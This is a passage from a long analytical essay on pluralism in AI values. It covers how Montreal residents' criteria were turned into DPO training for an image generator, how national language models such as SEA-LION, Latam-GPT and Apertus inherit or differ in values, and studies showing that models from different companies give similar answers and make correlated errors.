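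One reply is that carrying out a task as someone meant it takes common sense, which includes a good deal of morality. An assistant told to reduce the father's heating bill should know not to let him freeze. Defenders of the modest aim answer that children acquire this kind of sense without any theory of ethics, and that slight errors in it are tolerable as long as the system isn't pushing some goal to the extreme.

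The defenders seem right about narrow tasks. Booking the father a taxi to the hospital doesn't require an account of value pluralism. "Should he move to a care home?" is harder because the daughter hasn't said what standard to use, so any helpful reply will have to supply one or ask her for it. The modest aim leaves values to the user and the institutions around her, and requires the model only to understand them. It closely resembles steerable pluralism, and it works best for people who already know what they want and make the request themselves, whereas the father has set no task.

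The roadmap also assumes that what a person wants comes first and shared norms come later. On one reading of Confucian ethics, the norms come first, because people learn what to want from rituals and obligations that existed before them. A daughter brought up this way may be asking what she owes her father, and asking her what she would prefer doesn't address that. Much of the research that follows the roadmap is open to the same criticism, because its surveys and rater comparisons record each person's answers separately and leave out how family and neighbours shaped them.

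## Montreal street images: what is lost when residents' values become training data

Opinion surveys ask people to choose among answers written by someone else. In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also asked Montreal residents to supply the categories. Over two years, they worked with 30 community organizations, including a Congolese community centre and an LGBTQ+ centre, to adapt an image generator to what residents wanted from streets, parks and squares. Community members could then use it to picture changes to their neighbourhoods and explain their ideas to architects, according to *Artificial Intelligence Alignment for Inclusion (AIAI)*, the project page from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The researchers documented nearly every step from residents' words to the model's parameters, so readers can see what the team kept and dropped.

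### From 634 concepts to 37,710 comparisons

In six workshops, 28 participants described their reactions to images of existing public spaces, producing 634 concepts such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. Merging similar concepts reduced the list to 35. Participants then ranked and refined these in another workshop and 34 interviews, until six criteria remained: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Mushkani (2026) explains in his doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, that the criteria were chosen for importance and local relevance as well as how often people mentioned them, which gives rare but serious needs some protection.

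Many of the original concepts were kept as examples in the definitions. Accessibility, for instance, covers ramps and tactile indicators. The connections between concepts were less well preserved. Some participants found safety and comfort hard to separate, but the two became distinct criteria with separate ratings.

The next step replaced real places with generated ones. Participants, working in groups with a computer scientist and an urban architect, wrote 440 prompts describing public spaces. GPT-4o wrote about 2,910 more, roughly 87% of the total. The researchers gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture guided by a written prompt. They generated up to 20 images per prompt and kept the four that differed most, which gave residents 13,462 images to judge. Residents could now choose only among pictures that the untuned model could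 already draw. If it never drew a usable ramp, residents could not choose a picture with one. Haghighi and colleagues describe the same limit for evaluators of language models.

Eighteen participants then compared pairs of images on a website. For each pair, they saw three of the six criteria, chosen at random because rating all six was tiring. For each criterion, they moved a slider towards the better image or left it in the middle. The instructions told them to rely on their own experience and to ignore any people or animals in the pictures. Ignoring people fits badly with the diversity criterion, which the researchers define partly as the representation of different demographic groups. Someone who feels at home in a square because of who else goes there could say so only in an optional comment.

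After removing quality checks and incomplete answers, the researchers had 37,710 comparisons. The dataset still contains much of what participants expressed, including their answers on each criterion, their neutral answers and, with their consent, how they described their own identities, but the next step left most of this out.

### How preference tuning works

The researchers tuned the image generator on 35,510 of the comparisons using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains directly on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, without a reward model.

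The training program keeps a copy of the original model for reference. It asks how much more likely the tuned model is than the original to produce the preferred image, and asks the same about the rejected image. It then adjusts the parameters to widen the gap between the two. For each pair, it tries to lower

−log σ(β [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))]),

where w is the preferred image, l is the rejected one, p is the tuned model's probability and p₀ is the original's. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how much a given change counts. Before tuning, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and σ gives 0.5, no better than a coin toss at predicting which image people prefer. If β is 1, doubling the probability of the preferred image and halving that of the rejected one raises this to 0.8. (Image generators can't easily compute such probabilities, so the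 version for images estimates them from how well each model removes noise from a picture.)

This formula requires one winner and one loser, while each comparison in Montreal had up to three slider positions. The researchers reduced each position to a plain preference, discarding how strongly the person felt, and took a majority vote across the criteria. They did this separately for each person's answer, so residents did not outvote one another. But all the answers trained a single model, which has no record of who gave which answer.

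Suppose a resident compares pictures of two squares. One has a ramp and few benches, and the other has shade, plenty of benches and a flight of steps. She prefers the first for accessibility and the second for comfort and invitingness. The second wins by two criteria to one, so tuning makes the model more likely to generate squares like it, even though a wheelchair user couldn't get in.

The random choice of criteria also affects which image wins. Suppose a resident prefers one image for accessibility, safety and inclusivity, and the other for the remaining three criteria. Of the twenty possible sets of three criteria, ten make the first image win and ten make the second win, although her opinion is the same each time. Over thousands of comparisons, these accidents should roughly cancel out, leaving a tendency to favour images that do well on most criteria. Residents then have no way to express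 that one need overrides the rest.

Neutral answers were no use for training. DPO's developers designed it for clear preferences, and its users commonly discard ties, more by convention than necessity. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested two variants that learn from ties by pushing the gap in the formula towards zero. In translation and summarization, the variants could train on ties without the loss of quality that ties caused in ordinary DPO. A similar method might have kept the neutral answers from Montreal, but only by treating each one as a judgement that the two images were equally good.

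### What the neutral answers mean

Participants compared images from the tuned model with images from the original. They preferred the tuned model 700 times and the original 300 times, and gave about 1,100 neutral answers. They chose the tuned model 70% of the time when they had a preference, but they had none in about half of the comparisons. Mushkani and colleagues put the total at 2,200, but the counts add up to 2,100, the figure in Mushkani's thesis.

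The tuning therefore had some effect on the values the images reflect. The effect was strongest for comfort and invitingness, on which participants had expressed the most preferences during training. Walkways became clearer and seating improved, but ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs still appeared inconsistently. When the researchers tuned a version on accessibility alone and prompted it for a shopping mall with ramps, it added more stairs.

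The evaluation is also weak evidence of what other Montrealers would think, because most of the judges had helped develop the criteria in workshops. Two participants who joined after those workshops showed no clear preference for either model. Two people can't establish much, but the workshops may have taught the other judges what to look for.

In his thesis, Mushkani considers several explanations for the neutral answers. The criterion may not be visible in a picture, as participants often reported for inclusivity. Both images may be acceptable, with each better in some respects. A vague prompt may also have produced two similar images, which would help explain why prompts written by people led to fewer neutral answers than those written by GPT-4o. The neutral answers were also ambiguous because participants were told to use the middle of the slider both when the images were equally suitable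 and when neither was suitable, so a resident who found both squares hostile gave the same answer as one who found both welcoming.

Mushkani checked whether similar or poor-quality images could account for the neutral answers. Both made neutral answers more common, but they were still common for inclusivity and diversity when the images were clear and quite different. He takes this as a sign that the values themselves are contested, but that doesn't follow. Residents might agree completely about what inclusion is and still be unable to judge it from an image, because even a sharp, distinctive picture of a square can't show whether people get harassed there.

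Discussion might have resolved some of the uncertainty. In another study in the thesis, twelve people rated street images alone, discussed them in small groups and then rated them together. Agreement rose on all four criteria, although it remained lower for inclusivity than for aesthetics. The people whose comparisons were used to train the image generator worked alone, with a suggested time of 15 to 30 seconds per pair.

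### Ontological flattening

Mushkani (2026) uses the Montreal project in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* to argue that AI can flatten people's ontologies even while it accommodates their values. He defines "ontological flattening" as turning contested, local meanings into a narrow technical category or measure that people treat as neutral and find hard to challenge.

He diagnoses flattening only when four conditions hold:

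- The original concept is contested, or depends on its context or history.
- The system fixes it as a restricted category, measure, target or rule for combining answers.
- Disagreement, uncertainty or context disappears, or becomes noise.
- The people affected have no meaningful power to contest or revise the result.

This differs from bias, which auditors usually measure against an existing set of labels. An audit might find that a generator draws safer-looking squares for rich districts than for poor ones. Mushkani asks whether "safe" should be a single label at all, and who had the authority to make it one. A measurement can be consistent and still oversimplify a concept if its target leaves out other legitimate meanings.

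He accepts that every AI system has to simplify. He thinks this is reasonable if the system has a limited scope, its makers document their reasons and keep a record of alternatives and dissent, and the people affected can seek revision or appeal.

The Montreal project is a partial case by these standards. Inclusivity is contested, and the tuning reduced it to one vote among three. But residents helped choose the criteria, and the published dataset preserves the neutral answers that the training ignored. Mushkani writes of a "residual compression risk" and notes that his evidence about who had long-term authority over revision and use is incomplete.

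Oddly, his definition means that the diagnosis of flattening would no longer apply if the project gave residents a right of appeal, because they would then have some power over the result. Yet the model would have the same parameters and draw the same pictures, and its training would have discarded the same answers. Flattening combines a claim about what a system can represent with a claim about who controls it, and it would be clearer to make the two claims separately.

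Mushkani distinguishes outcome pluralism from procedural pluralism. Outcome pluralism concerns what a system produces, and includes all three forms in the 2024 roadmap. Procedural pluralism requires that the people affected have standing, meaning that they can influence, contest or revise decisions about the system instead of only supplying data. These decisions include how to define the problem, which categories to use, what counts as evidence, and how to combine answers. A workshop lets people speak, but it gives them standing only if somebody has to act on what they say, or at least respond to it.

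The evidence for these claims is limited, as Mushkani acknowledges. His paper is a qualitative synthesis of existing literature, eleven expert interviews that he reports only as general themes, and three of his own projects, all about cities and mostly about images. It includes no new experiment. He admits that choosing cases for their relevance risks confirming what he already thought. In work on chatbots, Haghighi and colleagues also distinguish a system's values from its ontology, which gives that part of the argument some independent support. Neither paper shows that giving people standing leads to better systems.

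### Whether revising the criteria would be enough

In his thesis, Mushkani proposes that cities keep a "value register", a public list of criteria that people can revise and that shows which are settled and which are contested. A "disagreement log" would record who differed and why. Residents could use these to split inclusivity into several criteria, for example, and make new comparisons for another round of tuning. Engineers could also learn preferences for each criterion separately, so that accessibility no longer loses to benches and shade by two votes to one.

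These changes would probably produce a better image generator, but they would not satisfy a critic who wants a different kind of system. Hui's complaint that multiculturalism adds values to a technology without changing the technology itself would still apply. Some of what residents care about also can't appear in a generated picture, whatever criteria the generator is tuned on. A man who has fallen twice this winter needs to know whether anyone clears the snow from the ramp, and a picture of an imaginary ramp would not show this.

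Other defects look easier to fix. In a half-day workshop described in *WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025), five groups used the same image generator. Participants reported that it had trouble with reduced mobility, local architecture and bilingual prompts, and that many of its images looked polished but out of context. More local training data could help with all of these problems.

La Converse's *Between Policies and Lived Experiences* describes a different kind of system that already exists in Montreal, an interactive map of more than a hundred places that their users consider inclusive. People can add to the map and correct it. Each entry is a real place that somebody has visited, so it could in principle include a warning about the snow. But the generator was meant to show residents a square that nobody has built yet, which a map of existing places can't do. The map is also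 ordinary web software, so it would meet only the looser standard for technodiversity, as the group-based social network did.

Procedural pluralism goes further than revising six criteria because it also gives residents authority over what problem to solve. Under the rules in Mushkani's thesis, a city could not deploy a high-impact system for public space without a charter stating its purpose and limits, and residents could seek to have a harmful system suspended or withdrawn. Residents with a real say in that charter might ask for the map, or for better snow clearing and no AI at all. This would partly answer a critic who wants people to be able to choose other technologies. Residents might also choose the image generator, since participants in the half-day workshop said that seeing images immediately helped them exchange ideas. A critic who still objected would be overruling the residents.

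Standing also doesn't give community organizations the means to build an alternative. The Montreal researchers tuned their model on a single graphics processor, but training a new image generator on different assumptions would cost far more than 30 community organizations could normally afford. In practice, they could adapt a model someone else had released or build something much simpler, like the map.

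## Language models made in different countries

Unlike most community organizations, governments and large companies can afford to train new models. Developers in China, France, the Gulf states, Switzerland and elsewhere have built language models, nearly all using the same kind of technology as American ones. Comparing them is a rough test of whether models that share this technology can differ in their values.

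### How models describe political figures

The main comparison is in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published it in January 2026, according to the reference list of *Prompt Governance?* (2026).

Earlier researchers had mostly given models political questionnaires. Buyl and colleagues thought questionnaires were a poor guide to models' everyday behaviour, because few users ask a chatbot to fill one in and the answers change with small changes in wording. They instead asked 19 models to describe people, using prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They then pasted each description into a new conversation and asked the same model what the description's author probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own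 description of Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets, as neutral.

The preprint covers 3,991 politicians, activists, soldiers, writers and others from a database built on Wikipedia. Each had a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), and the researchers prompted each model in whichever of these it supported. They also tagged people by political position, using 61 tags such as support for the European Union or hostility to it. This let them calculate how favourably each model, in each language, described people with a given position.

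The language of the prompt clearly affected which people the models favoured. When prompted in English, French or Spanish, models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and the environment. They favoured people with a positive view of China when prompted in Chinese, critics of the West when prompted in Russian, and advocates of free markets when prompted in Arabic.

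Ratings also differed by the region of the model's maker, in broadly similar directions. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights and minority groups. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and were less favourable to these people. American models prompted in English gave much better ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did, while the Chinese models gave much better ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

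Models made in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive views, while xAI's Grok favoured people who stress national sovereignty. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, contrary to what the companies' public images would suggest. In China, Alibaba's Qwen favoured people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured people associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one.

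The study has some weaknesses. Each model rated its own descriptions, so two equally warm descriptions could get different scores if one model is less likely to recognize praise. The regional averages also mix languages in different proportions, because not every model supports all six languages. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify causes, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models. One cause is probably the training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies showing that governments' control of the media affects what models write.

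### Whether the country of origin predicts a model's values

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), a large study, seems to contradict Buyl and colleagues. The researchers gave ten Chinese and ten American models the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about moral concerns such as care and loyalty, then compared the results with answers from thousands of people in the two countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting them in Chinese, or giving them a Chinese persona, made only a slight difference.

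Both findings can be true, because Buyl and colleagues compared models with one another and subtracted whatever the groups had in common, while *Made-in China* compared models with people. Suppose Chinese people average 2 on a five-point question and Americans average 4, while Chinese models average 3.3 and American models 3.8. The models differ by country of origin, but both groups are closer to the American average. The subject may also matter, since a Chinese company has strong reasons to control what its model writes about Hong Kong's opposition and much weaker reasons to adjust its answers about loyalty.

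*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) gives more support to the idea that Chinese models have Chinese values. It scored models on psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions for comparing national cultures, and concluded that two Chinese models, taken together, closely reflect Chinese values. But one of the two, DeepSeek, scored higher on indulgence than any other model, contrary to Hofstede's figures for China. The paper suggests that the two models capture different, equally valid perspectives on Chinese culture. That may be true, but if a score that contradicts Hofstede's figures can count as another valid perspective, it is hard to think of a result that would count against the conclusion.

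*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the distance between models' answers to moral questionnaires and those of people in various countries. It includes models from a European company, France's Mistral, although they are now old. Mistral's large model was closer to French people (0.40) than Alibaba's large Qwen model (0.61) or Meta's large Llama model (1.51). However, it was slightly closer still to Moroccans and Egyptians, and Mistral's small model was further from the French (3.74) than any other model in the study. Distance from French answers therefore varied far more between these two Mistral models than among the three companies' large models.

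*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek voted on 5,555 divisive resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, the three American models were closest to Russia, DeepSeek was closest to France, and all four were furthest from the United States. The models often endorsed broadly worded principles on development or arms control that the US government rejects as part of a larger diplomatic package, so their votes need not reflect Russia's reasons. Because the study used only resolutions that had passed, a model that voted yes on nearly all of them, as GPT-5 did, would also end up close to the countries that usually vote with the majority.

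Small changes to the prompt can also change the result. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) tested how four models scored policies endorsed by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. When the models gave only a number, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave lower scores to policies with Chinese or Russian backing. When they also had to give a short justification, Gemini's penalties shrank, while DeepSeek began to penalize Chinese and Russian backing sharply. Someone who ran only the second test might have concluded that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, is firmly biased against China.

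Researchers can reduce the effect of wording by asking each question in several ways. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* gave seven models a political test in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of each statement. Answers still varied considerably by language and model family, and larger models consistently leaned further towards the libertarian left. The differences between models therefore don't come only from wording, but the maker's country doesn't reliably predict them.

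### Adapting an imported model

Governments that want their own language model often build on someone else's. William Tjhi, head of artificial intelligence at the national programme AI Singapore, complained that language models had developed around the American West Coast and China and reflected the worldviews of those places, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. AI Singapore's alternative is SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia. Its developers trained the first version from scratch, with at most 7 billion parameters, but have since used base models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and one from Switzerland.

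In 2025 AI Singapore moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Alibaba had trained the Qwen model on 36 trillion tokens. The regional version received another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, less than 0.3% of the original amount.

Version 4.5 of AI Singapore's SEA-LION model, from May 2026, comes in editions based on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. According to the documentation, *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, the developers did no further pretraining for the Qwen edition. They kept Qwen's architecture and tokenizer, merged models, and used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match a "teacher" model's probabilities for each token. AI Singapore supplied the training examples, in languages including Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese. But the teacher was a much larger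 Qwen model, so the probabilities the student learned to match also came from Alibaba, Qwen's developer. The SEA-LION developers warn that the model has "not been aligned for safety" and leave that work to its users.

A daughter in Hanoi might get better Vietnamese from this model than from the original Qwen, but the method doesn't ensure that she gets a Vietnamese view of what she owes her father, unless the training examples happened to contain one.

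Developers led by CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, made Latam-GPT by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on about 230 billion words of regional text, which they had permission to use. They then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, helped launch the model in February 2026, and its makers offer it as a public good for governments, universities and companies to adapt, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, a researcher's analysis of the model, corrects news reports that it was "built entirely in the region". The team collected the data and trained the model there, but started from Meta's parameters.

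Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* points out that fine-tuning keeps the base model's tokenizer, attention mechanisms and cultural biases, and describes CENIA's extra regional training as a middle path. Users of Latam-GPT also have to accept Meta's licence, according to CENIA's documentation. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* notes that the team released the parameters in June 2026 without benchmark results or a technical report. It is therefore too early to say whether the regional text changed the model's values.

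Cost is an obvious reason to import a base model. In slides for a talk in Lima, Florez (2026) estimated the computing needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. The usual rule is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

Florez estimated this at 39 days on 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips. But each chip would have to perform almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second without pause, which is about its theoretical maximum, so a real training run would take considerably longer.

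### Training from scratch in Switzerland

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained language models from scratch. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 processors. The developers published the parameters, the code and the scripts for rebuilding the training data. According to CSCS (2026), the aim is a "sovereign AI infrastructure" that doesn't depend on commercial models.

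Little of Apertus is specifically Swiss. Its pretraining text came from the worldwide web in 1,811 languages, and an appendix to the team's paper lists possible Swiss sources that weren't used for pretraining. On the team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland, the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 60.2%, below Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (68.6%) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B (72.7%).

The team adapted its tokenizer from Mistral's. A tokenizer that breaks one language into more pieces than another makes the same sentence take more computation to process, so the team compared four tokenizers on 55 languages and chose the one that kept this burden most even. The model is a transformer, like Llama. The team started with a standard Llama-style model and changed the activation function, a small formula inside each layer, and the method for adjusting parameters. With these and other changes, a 3-billion-parameter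 test model matched the Llama-style one after training on 30–40% fewer tokens. The team made the changes for efficiency and stability, not because of a Swiss way of understanding the world.

Some of the developers' values, namely respect for authors and for privacy, did affect pretraining. The developers removed text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even where an earlier crawl had already collected it. They also changed the training objective, which is still next-token prediction but leaves out about 2% of tokens, a method called Goldfish loss. Because the model is not trained to predict those tokens, it is much less likely to recite a whole passage word for word.

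For controversial questions, the Apertus team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, drawing on values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. Apertus and several Llama and Qwen models wrote candidate replies. Qwen3-32B, a model from a Chinese company, then scored the replies from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the Charter, and the team used those scores in further training. Qwen3-32B also decided which questions counted as controversial, using a method that had agreed with human labels 73% of the time in a test.

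The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the Charter. On average, 97.3% of the answers that took a side on an article agreed with it. Few people object to principles such as preventing harm or communicating respectfully, so this high agreement is less impressive than it looks. The Swiss residents also judged finished articles, whereas residents in Montreal had helped to choose the criteria. One article, under which the model should support fair group decisions, bears directly on the care-home question, but respondents ranked it among the less important.

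| | SEA-LION v4.5 (Qwen edition) | Latam-GPT | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining data** | Alibaba's | Meta's, then regional text | Worldwide text, filtered by the Swiss team |
| **Tokenizer** | Alibaba's | Presumably Meta's | Adapted from Mistral's |
| **Architecture** | Alibaba's | Meta's | Swiss changes to a Llama-style design |
| **Post-training** | Local examples, Alibaba's model as teacher | Local fine-tuning | Swiss mixture of mostly existing data, with Llama and Qwen replies |
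| **Rules of conduct** | No safety alignment | Meta's licence sets terms of use | Swiss charter |

The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026 after continuing to train the earlier models. It has the same architecture, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. It follows the Apertus Charter, formerly the Swiss AI Charter, more closely than the earlier models did, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). AI Singapore's list *SEA-LION v4* includes a model built on Apertus, which adds to the imported base models used in Southeast Asia.

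### Differences of opinion inside one technology

The best evidence that values can vary without a change of architecture comes from single models. When one model describes the same politicians more favourably in one language than in another, its architecture and parameters are the same in both cases. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* also reports that altering models' internal activity as they ran shifted their political positions. Comparisons between models from different countries are weaker evidence, because the models differ in data, post-training and details of architecture all at once.

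So at least some values, in the causal sense, can differ without a different technical lineage. That conclusion covers opinions about politicians and answers to moral questionnaires, which may be among the easiest things to vary. None of these studies tests whether a system that maximises a total can respect rights, which Gabriel doubts. If *Made-in China* is right that Chinese models still answer like Americans, a different developer may not be enough to produce different values either.

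A defender of Hui could accept all of this and reply that these are differences of opinion within one technology. Buyl and colleagues could put 19 models on one chart because every model takes a typed question about a named person and returns text that another prompt can score from negative to positive. Chinese and American models disagree about Hong Kong's opposition much as two newspapers printed on the same presses might. Hui wondered whether Huawei would produce only another Android in Chinese, and a Qwen model that handles Vietnamese better is a similar case.

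*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives this reply some support. The study gave 13 models moral problems in six languages. Changing the language changed the models' judgements, but the moral concepts behind those judgements varied less. A model might advise in Hindi that the father stay at home and in English that he move to a care home, while weighing the same abstract considerations both times.

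Finding the same concepts in different models doesn't show that the technology is responsible, because the models learn from overlapping text, which could produce shared concepts just as easily as a shared design could. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train an ordinary language model on the writings of one tradition, or a different kind of system on the usual text. SEA-LION and Latam-GPT keep most of what their imported base models learned, and Apertus learned from web text from around the world, so none of the three provides either test.

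If every value that developers can train into a language model counts as mere opinion, as this reply implies, a defender of Hui also needs to name a value that they can't train into one. National models are unlikely to supply an example, since their makers set out to build better or more independent language models, not to replace language models with something else.

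## Models from different companies that give the same answers

Suppose the daughter doubts the advice about her father and asks another company's assistant for a second opinion. That opinion helps her little if both models lean the same way and make the same mistakes. Chinese and American models can disagree about politicians, but she can't infer from this how much answers generally differ between companies.

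### Fifty answers from each model

The main study of this question is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 37,426 short English questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They used GPT-4o to pick out the 26,070 that have many reasonable answers, and named this dataset Infinity-Chat. Of these questions, 58% ask for creative writing and 15% ask for ideas. The researchers put 100 of them to more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each question 50 times, on settings that allow a lot of randomness.

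To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

Models repeated themselves. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between pairs of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two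 models gave an identical motto for a self-help page, but both were Alibaba's.

In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted the 1,250 answers. Most fell into two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

The researchers also collected 31,250 human judgements of the models' answers, with 25 people judging each item. Some judgements were ratings from 1 to 5 and others were choices between two answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better. Reward models, which score replies during post-training, matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or found the answers about equally good. Training on these scores could make models less likely to give answers that people like just as much.

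### How large the effect is

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and collected new ones from 15 others. Their main objection is that random pairs make a poor baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a format and some vocabulary, so their similarity score is fairly high even if their ideas differ. Pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. An average of 0.71 between two companies' models is therefore about what we would expect if their answers contained different ideas.

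Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is also more cautious than the wording Schaeffer and colleagues quote from it. It describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

The critics found that river metaphors for time were even more common than the original plot suggested. A river appeared in 90% of the original models' metaphors and 81% of the newer models' metaphors. Weaving appeared in only 3% of the original models' answers, and the rest used various rarer comparisons. Of the twelve topics the critics tried, time was also one of those with the least varied answers.

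The rare answers matter because a user or a company may be able to get them without retraining the model. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas didn't clearly rise, and the researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were good.

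Nobody knows how many people would also have written about a river, a comparison at least as old as Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) uses an existing set of human answers in 13 languages, but has only about three per question, compared with 50 from each model. One comparison, cited in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), supports the original claim. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

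### Wrong in the same way

Similarity between models is easier to measure on questions that have a correct answer. Suppose three models each fail on 20% of 1,000 questions. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the questions, or 8. If they fail on the same questions, all three fail together on 200. A majority vote would cut the failures from 200 to 104 in the first case but wouldn't help in the second.

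Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used 14,042 multiple-choice questions that 71 models had answered for Helm, a public leaderboard. On average, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

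The researchers then estimated which factors increase agreement between two models. Having the same maker added about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the second leaderboard. Having the same architecture added 8 points on the second leaderboard, the only one that records architecture. Separately, if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement rose by about 13 points on Helm and 5 on the second leaderboard. The most accurate models therefore tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

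One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A connection still seems very likely, and if there is one, a count of companies overstates the number of separately built models.

The practical harm can be large. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview, though some of them may have been unsuitable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem with voting. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%,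 below the best single model's 90.5%.

Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others. If no model fails on the easier half of the 1,000 questions, and each independently fails on 40% of the harder half, each still fails on 20% overall, but all three fail together on 32 questions instead of 8. The increase comes entirely from the same questions being hard for all three. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) adjusted for difficulty in the two leaderboards' data and found that the excess agreement shrank substantially, becoming slightly negative for some pairs of models.

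They warn that correcting for question difficulty can also hide real similarities between models. Researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own failures, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated. They looked similar only when other companies' models were included in the comparison.

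*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) partly avoids this problem by measuring difficulty on a separate group of models. It tested leading commercial models as judges of which of two replies is better. The errors of judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as among Google's own Gemini models (0.40), and allowing for difficulty barely changed this. With an average correlation of 0.44, six judges provide only as much independent evidence as

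6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9

judges would. This is the best evidence that the likeness among leading models isn't just a matter of hard questions, although the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

### Why the models agree

Jiang and colleagues do not settle why the models give similar answers. Companies collect much of their training text from the same web and post-train their assistants in similar ways. They may also train models on text that other companies' models wrote, either deliberately or because the web now contains so much of it. Another possibility is that good models agree because they are converging on the truth.

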